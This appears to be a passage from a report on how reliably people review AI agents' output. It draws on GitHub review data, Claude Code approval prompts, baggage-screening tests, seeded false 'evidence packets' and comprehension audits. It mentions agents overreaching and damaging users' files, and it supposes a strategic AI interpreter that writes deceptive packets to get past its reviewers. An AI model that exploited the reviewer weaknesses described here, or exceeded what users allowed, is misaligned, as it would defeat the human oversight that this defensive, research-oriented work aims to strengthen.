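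The researchers favour habituation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since people have less to write about code they are happy to approve. If approvals never came with comments, the 72.1% of reviews that withheld approval in the first tenth would have averaged 1.01 / 0.721 = 1.40 comments each, and the 57.6% that did so in the last tenth would have averaged 0.79 / 0.576 = 1.37. The extra approvals would then explain nearly the whole 22% drop in comments, and reviewers who still had objections would have made about as many comments per review as before.

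Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found similar results in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data. They examined about 10,000 of the comments and found no steady decline in vocabulary range, references to specific code or the share that requested action. The average comment had 17.6 words at the start and 17.5 at the end. They confirmed the rise in approvals but described it as small.

Neither analysis measured code quality, so neither can show that reviewers let more bad code through. The code may have improved, since the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025 and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Yu, Jia and colleagues tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that approvals rose with experience. But the two are hard to separate because a reviewer gains experience only as time passes, and half of the reviewers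 had 17 reviews or fewer. The follow-up suggests that counting defects found after merging would be the cleanest test.

A developer that spot-checks evidence packets could face the same ambiguity. Suppose 10% of its packets are false and reviewers catch 57% of the false ones they open. They will reject 5.7% of the sample, not counting sound packets they reject by mistake. If the rejection rate later halves, as the rate of requested corrections did on GitHub, the developer can't tell from that rate alone whether the interpreter is submitting half as many false packets or reviewers are catching half as large a share of them.

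### Whether a person looks at all

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. They collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects with changes from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests received no human review. By February 2026, that share fell to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones.

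A minority of projects did most of the unreviewed merging. In the median project, the share of changes merged without review stayed near zero for both agents and people. Among projects that did skip reviews, the unreviewed share of agents' changes was 69% for tests and 25% for bug fixes, which suggests that developers chose what to skip based on risk. Review also slowed, with the median time to merge an agent's change rising from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026.

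Whether these reviews were independent depends on whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer. The following figures are averages across projects for the whole period, so the share without review is higher than it was at the end of the period.

| People who examined the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
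| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as a reviewer. The last three rows then add up to 65.5% of agent-written changes examined by someone other than the author, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible. The stricter one seems better for a safety case, because a researcher who chose the interpreter's task and hopes for a certain answer should not count as an independent reviewer of the packet.

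Duma and colleagues reported in May 2026 that, of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

However, much of this seems to reflect which projects the agents were working in. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's. They also counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, though someone may have read them carefully and approved them without commenting.

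A reviewer may also comment without inspecting the code. The researchers tried to separate real criticism from remarks such as "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), but gave up because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often. Reviewers also used comments to instruct AI tools. These instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes in the shared projects and under 2% of those on human-written changes.

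### More code for each comment

Projects that build AI are probably the most like interpretability work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI development. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

People reviewed roughly 80% of merged changes that showed no sign of AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically eight points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by number of regular contributors instead of number of pull requests.

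Human comments per thousand lines of code fell much more. By June 2026, the rate was down to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and 36% for changes with it. The monthly figures imply that total human comments rose from about 54,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 108,000 in the second quarter of 2026, excluding a few very high-volume accounts. Over the same period, the reviewed changes grew from about 14 million lines to 59 million, partly because the later period includes more projects.

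Most of the decline in comments per line comes from larger changes. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 630, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.14. Reviewers probably examine each line less closely than before, even though some of the added lines may need little attention because the count includes automatically generated files. AI reviewers may also now make some of the comments that people used to make.

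The high-volume accounts received the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, although the June figure was 44% in projects that were active throughout. The researchers selected the accounts by volume and did not check whether AI wrote the code. An interpreter that submits 10,000 packets a quarter would be more like these accounts than like an ordinary contributor.

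All four sets of findings can be true because they measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues and Duma and colleagues count whether a person left any trace on a change, which is closest to coverage. Yu, Jia and colleagues count the verdicts in reviews that people carried out, and those verdicts depend on both code quality and the catch rate. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention. A project could start reviewing every change its agents submit while its reviewers approve more readily and say less about each line.

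The dates and samples also differ. Yu, Jia and colleagues used records that end in July 2025, when the share of unreviewed changes was only beginning to fall. Agarwal and colleagues included smaller projects and followed them into 2026.

### What developers say they do

In surveys, developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. In the same survey, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if some doubt remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 62.5% of respondents had adopted deeper checks, such as running the code themselves, because AI code can look clean and still be wrong.

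People may overstate their diligence, but the surveys don't necessarily contradict the GitHub records. Reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's in January 2025. They may start out suspicious and relax with experience, while still thinking of themselves as strict.

People who are careful in one kind of review may not be careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more, so knowing about the danger was not enough to make them careful.

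### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can pause before running a command and ask the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping by itself, because most commands are harmless. If 97% of commands were safe and users rejected only the other 3%, they would be perfect reviewers. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the correct response was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the dangerous command never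 ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated classifier, which judges each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Fatigue is also only a small part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Regular breaks could at best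 have brought the later catch rate back to 17%.

Other research supports the idea that people approve prompts out of habit. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The prompts may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and links 105 of them to the user's review. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script.

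Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the test while making the classifier the default for most of its subscribers, and it promoted longer uninterrupted sessions in the same post. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, recalls that a member of the Claude Code team told an audience the month before that the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". A fair comparison would also need to show how often the classifier and the testers rejected safe commands in this experiment, but the post includes neither rate. An earlier version of the classifier had blocked only 0.4% of the harmless commands in ordinary use by Anthropic's staff.

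The test may understate how well people review commands, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Anthropic was more cautious about comparing the classifier with human reviewers in an earlier post. The version described there missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user allowed, and Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

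An independent experiment found much better human performance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. The difference is too small to mean much with so few participants.

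These participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were bad. Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt among many good ones, and laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people miss more when targets are rare. The actions these participants reviewed were also easier to understand than shell commands. But fewer prompts alone did not make people careful. A third group in Yan's experiment set general rules in advance, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, yet they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask" and then approved the actions when prompted.

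### From commands and code to evidence packets

The 13.6% figure should not replace the 57% estimate for packet reviewers. A user may spend a few seconds on a prompt that interrupts other work, while a packet reviewer has about two hours and no other task. Claude Code's users also seem to think harder when they have more to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, though they may reject a plan simply because they don't like it. A packet has an argument and a conclusion, so it is more like a plan than a command.

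The slower pace may also delay any decline. At about nine packets a week, each reviewer would reach the fiftieth in the sixth week. Packet reviewers should mostly avoid the decline if attention fades because prompts arrive in quick succession, but if it fades because item after item turns out to be fine, the decline may only come later. The GitHub reviewers also worked at a leisurely pace, and their approvals still rose, though the reason is unclear.

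A developer can at least calculate the effect of a decline. Suppose the catch rate fell steadily over the quarter from 57% to about 17%, the same proportional drop as in Anthropic's test. The average would be 37%, and a clean sample of 590 would allow for about 140 false packets among the 10,000 instead of about 90. Nobody has shown that packet review would deteriorate this much, but a developer that measures the catch rate only in the first week would not notice if it did.

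Large, complicated packets are likely to make review less reliable in both fields. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex. An interpreter that bundles ten experiments into one packet could weaken the review even if the developer allows extra time for it.

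Software reviewers can also run automated tests, and a mistake that passes them may later crash the program or bring complaints from users. Packet reviewers mostly lack this help. A software reviewer may be sensible to read less closely when the tests are good, and has some reason to trust the agent more when approved changes keep working. But tests don't catch everything, and rerunning a packet can reveal a wrong number as clearly as a test reveals a bug, so drift is a greater danger when the reviewer judges whether the result supports the claim.

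If the reviewer misjudges a packet of evidence, nothing crashes and no user complains. Someone who has approved 100 packets without hearing of a mistake may feel justified in trusting the interpreter, but they would probably have heard nothing even if ten had been false.

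## Measuring and sustaining what reviewers catch

Mistakes in evidence packets rarely come to light on their own, so a developer has to test its reviewers to learn what share of mistakes they catch. It can slip packets it knows to be false, called seeded packets, into the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for at least twenty years.

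### Fictional threats in real luggage

An airport's threat image projection system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that it typically does this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

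Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who spotted more of the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, so the fictional threats measure a real skill. But the screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones.

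The closest parallel in research is an experiment in which a journal recruited 607 peer reviewers and gave them reports of medical trials with nine major errors planted in each. The reviewers found 2.6 on average, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* puts the average between 2.58 and 3.0, depending on the paper, a catch rate of 29–33%. Peer reviewers usually read a paper without rerunning the work, so packet reviewers should do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts notice most serious errors.

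Nobody seems to have published such a test of the people who review AI agents' work at AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose one in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They point out that companies have let outsiders test their AI monitors with planted failures, but that no one has publicly tested the human reviewers behind those monitors this way. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) made a similar proposal for workplaces in general in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*.

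### Making, placing and scoring seeded packets

To make a seeded packet, someone outside the review team can take a packet that has already passed a thorough review, introduce one flaw, and rerun the experiment so that the numbers match the altered code. For example, a sound version of the packet about refusals would include questions about weapons, such as the museum curator's, among the harmless requests. The person could remove those questions, rerun the patching, and leave the conclusion unchanged, even though the new numbers would no longer support it.

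The flaws should vary in kind and difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, uses four kinds of error, each in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. It spreads these 12 errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy has suspiciously many, and keeps a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. A developer could likewise include some packets it has good reason to think are sound.

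The seeded packets should go directly into the review queue. Pistillo and colleagues suggest scattering flaws across all the agents' activity, which measures how much the whole system misses, including flaws in work that nobody opens. But if the developer scattered 60 seeded packets among the 10,000, its reviewers would open only three or four of them, too few to estimate a catch rate.

A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted flaw. Otherwise, someone who rejected every packet for lacking error bars would get a perfect score. The developer must keep a list of the seeded packets, hidden from the reviewers and the interpreter, and remove all of those packets before anyone relies on the evidence.

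### What 60 seeded packets reveal

Suppose the developer devotes 60 of its 590 reviews to seeded packets, and the reviewers catch 36. The measured catch rate is 36/60, or 60%. Luck has a large influence on a test of this size, and the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 72%. The reviewers find nothing false among the 530 real packets they check. To be cautious, the developer uses the lower end of the interval in the rule of three:

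3 / (530 × 0.47) ≈ 1.2%,

or about 120 false packets among the 10,000.

This bound could be too low for two reasons. The lower end of the interval is above the true catch rate at most 2.5% of the time, and the rule of three sets its limit too low at most 5% of the time. The chance of either error is at most 7.5%, so the developer has at least 92.5% confidence in the 1.2% figure. The developer could restore 95% confidence by allowing a 2.5% chance for each error, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.7 and raises the bound to about 1.5%, or 150 packets.

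Without seeded packets, the developer could have checked 590 real ones, but it would have had to take a catch rate from Bai and colleagues' experiment, which is compatible with any rate from one-third to four-fifths. At one-third, the bound is also about 150, so the seeded packets don't improve it much. They do let the developer measure its own reviewers' catch rate on its own packets, with a stated margin of error.

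Seeding more packets would not improve the bound. If the developer seeded 120 packets and the reviewers again caught 60%, the lower end of the interval would rise to 51%, but only 470 real checks would remain and the bound would be slightly worse, at about 125 packets. With only 20 seeded packets, the lower end would fall to 36% and the bound would be about 146.

An overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. With 15 seeded packets of each kind, the 36 catches might break down as follows.

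| Planted flaw | Caught, of 15 | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported number differs from the rerun | 14 | 93% | 68–100% |
| Code departs from the plan | 11 | 73% | 45–92% |
| Missing control experiment | 7 | 47% | 21–73% |
| Overlooked rival explanation | 4 | 27% | 8–55% |

If the real false packets all had overlooked rival explanations, the developer would have to use the 8% from the last row, and the 530 clean checks would be consistent with more than 700 false packets. Missing material deserves particular attention. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions of information.

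Sixty tests are enough to judge the team but not each reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Each of the developer's five reviewers would see 12 seeded packets a quarter, so reaching 100 would take more than two years. For decisions that affect someone's job, the researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8.

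The developer should spread the seeded packets over all 13 weeks to check whether the catch rate declines, though this would detect only a steep decline. With 30 seeded packets in each half of the quarter, the rate would have to fall by about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation.

Seeded packets may also improve the catch rate they measure, because they make up a tenth of the queue, so false packets are no longer so rare. Airports use fictional threats partly for this reason. So a developer can't measure the catch rate one quarter, stop seeding, and assume the rate will hold.

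### How seeded packets can mislead

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing fictional threats. They judged 34% unrealistic in some way. In some images, for example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it, or a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe.

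The effect on scores seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers tested 83 screeners and found that threats at odd angles to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot. They estimate that correcting the angles would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Odd angles alone therefore probably don't explain why screeners do worse in covert tests.

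A developer can adjust the bound for such a gap. In the later years of Buser and colleagues' study, screeners detected roughly 90% of the fictional threats and 79% of the smuggled items. If packet reviewers' catch rate on real flaws were lower in the same proportion, the 47% would become 41% and the bound would rise from 120 packets to about 140. Nobody knows whether the proportion is similar for packets.

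Copying flaws from real false packets would make the seeded ones more realistic, but the developer knows mainly about the flaws its reviewers caught, which are likely to be the easier ones. Flaws found only after a reviewer had approved the packet would make a harder test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for a random sample of AI-produced work, the kind of human review it had, its defects, and whether people found them during the review or later. If reviewers caught 12 flaws and nine more were found later in packets they had approved, their catch rate would be at most 12/21, or 57%. It would be lower if other flaws were never found, which is likely in interpretability.

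Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded packets. The average hit rate at the airport rose during the four years, and Buser and colleagues can't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same pictures too often. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average nears 90%. A developer should use each seeded packet only once per reviewer. It could also make harmless edits to some unflawed packets, so that reviewers can't identify the flawed ones by signs of editing.

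Screeners who encounter only fictional threats may assume that a bag is safe once they are told that the suspicious item isn't fictional. A packet reviewer could make the same mistake, so the developer should wait for the reviewer's final verdict before revealing whether a packet was seeded.

A more serious problem is that a strategic interpreter's falsehoods may look nothing like the planted ones. The developer could ask another AI system, or a copy of the interpreter, to write false packets designed to get past the reviewers. The reviewers' catch rate on these packets would be more relevant to deliberate deception than their catch rate on ordinary mistakes. It would still be a rough guide, because the real interpreter might be better at deception than the system that wrote the packets, and a copy of a deceptive interpreter might deliberately write unconvincing ones.

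Finally, seeded packets take time to review and to make. The 60 reviews use 132 hours. An airport's system draws its pictures from a library of about 1,000, but here somebody has to make the packets. If each took two hours to make, and those hours came out of the review budget, about 475 real checks would remain and the bound would rise to about 134 packets. The developer could save time by making 12 packets and giving each to all five reviewers, but the result would then depend on 12 flaws instead of 60, and the true margin of error would be wider than the usual formula gives.

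### Independent double review

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, though the best evidence comes from AI reviewers. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up when several reviewers check the same work.

For a random sample, though, the second reviewer's time is better spent on another packet. A second independent review would raise the catch rate from 57% to 82%, as it would for a decisive packet, but the developer could then check only 295 packets instead of 590. If reviewers found no false packets in those 295, the pile could still contain about 125, compared with about 90 if they had checked 590 packets once each and found none.

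It is still worth having two reviewers check a small part of the sample to see how often they agree. They should write their verdicts separately before they talk, because a confident colleague can influence a reviewer as easily as a confident write-up can. When they disagree, a third reviewer can find out whether one missed a flaw or the other rejected a sound packet.

### Committing to a judgement first

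Reviewers may depend less on the interpreter's conclusion if they have to form their own view before seeing it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with radiologists who first had to record a provisional answer. Those who committed first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

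Asking reviewers to make their own assessment first doesn't stop the AI from influencing them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own assessment moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's when they saw it. They relied on it more under time pressure, so a developer that adds this step should also allow time for it.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, summarises a 2021 experiment with 199 people on measures that force people to think before they accept an AI's answer. The measures reduced overreliance, which explaining the AI's answer had failed to do, but they did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the measures that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to satisfy such measures with meaningless text.

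A packet's plan usually reveals the claim, but the developer can still hide the results and the write-up. The developer can then ask the reviewer to write down what result would count against the claim and what else could explain a positive one. This directs attention to rival explanations, which reviewers probably miss most. Nobody has tested this step on interpretability evidence, but a developer could compare catch rates on seeded packets with and without it.

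### Rotation, daily limits and accountability

Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' code rose with experience. They suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person look into long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, but they did not test any of these measures. Rotation has a drawback for packets, since a reviewer who moves to a new project has to learn its code.

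Seeded packets make long runs of approvals easier to interpret. Suppose 1% of the real packets are false and a reviewer catches 57% of those. Without seeded packets, a run of 50 approvals has about a 75% chance of occurring. If a tenth of the queue is seeded and the reviewer catches 60% of the seeded packets, the chance falls to about 3%, and a run of 50 is a good reason to take a second look.

The EU allows airport screeners to work for only 20 minutes without a break, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study in which detection of fictional threats began to fall after ten minutes when screeners were busy. It fell by only 2% at first, then faster.

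These limits don't transfer directly to packet reviews, which take about two hours and are more varied. A cap of two full reviews a day would still be sensible, and it would hardly reduce the number completed. Under it, five reviewers working five days a week could complete 650 reviews in a quarter, more than the 590 they have time for. The cap would mainly stop people from leaving 30 packets until the last week.

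People may also check more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who saw themselves as accountable verified more and showed less automation bias. Signing a form may not make reviewers feel accountable. A developer could instead ask them to record what they reran, which rival explanations they considered and what would have changed their verdict, and tell them that someone may question them about these answers.

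### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues formalize that kind of questioning as a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. An auditor who had no part in the work selects a contribution, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, and studies the code, results and records. The team then gets short notice of a meeting that resembles a doctoral thesis defense and lasts up to about ninety minutes.

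Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must explain what the work does, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important point. The auditors try to find out what the team understood when it approved the work, and they follow up on answers that sound rehearsed.

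The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals should face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cram or cheat.

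Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the contributions would fail, 17 audits are 99% likely to include at least one of them. Like the calculation for finding a false packet, this assumes perfect reviewers. If auditors recognised only 57% of the teams that didn't understand their work, they would need 30 audits for the same chance of catching one. Even 17 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16% at 95% confidence, by the exact formula that Lijo gives for k clean checks, 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

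The auditors could question the reviewer who approved an evidence packet. This could expose rubber-stamping even when the packet is sound, so the auditors wouldn't need to find or make false ones. But a reviewer may understand an experiment perfectly and still overlook a rival explanation. The proposed grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement as matters for advice, not failures of comprehension. They also don't require people to explain a model's internal workings, which are the subject of an interpretability packet. A developer would need stricter rules on both points.

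Comprehension audits also take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits that would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's time. Auditing a single packet should take much less time than auditing the large contributions they have in mind.

No AI company has yet tried the procedure, and its grading rules are still rough. In the pilot, auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if every team passed, the pilot could not show whether the teams understood their work or the audits were too easy. To find out, the pilot could seed the audits too, by sending in a few volunteers who had read only an AI's summary of the work and seeing whether the auditors noticed.
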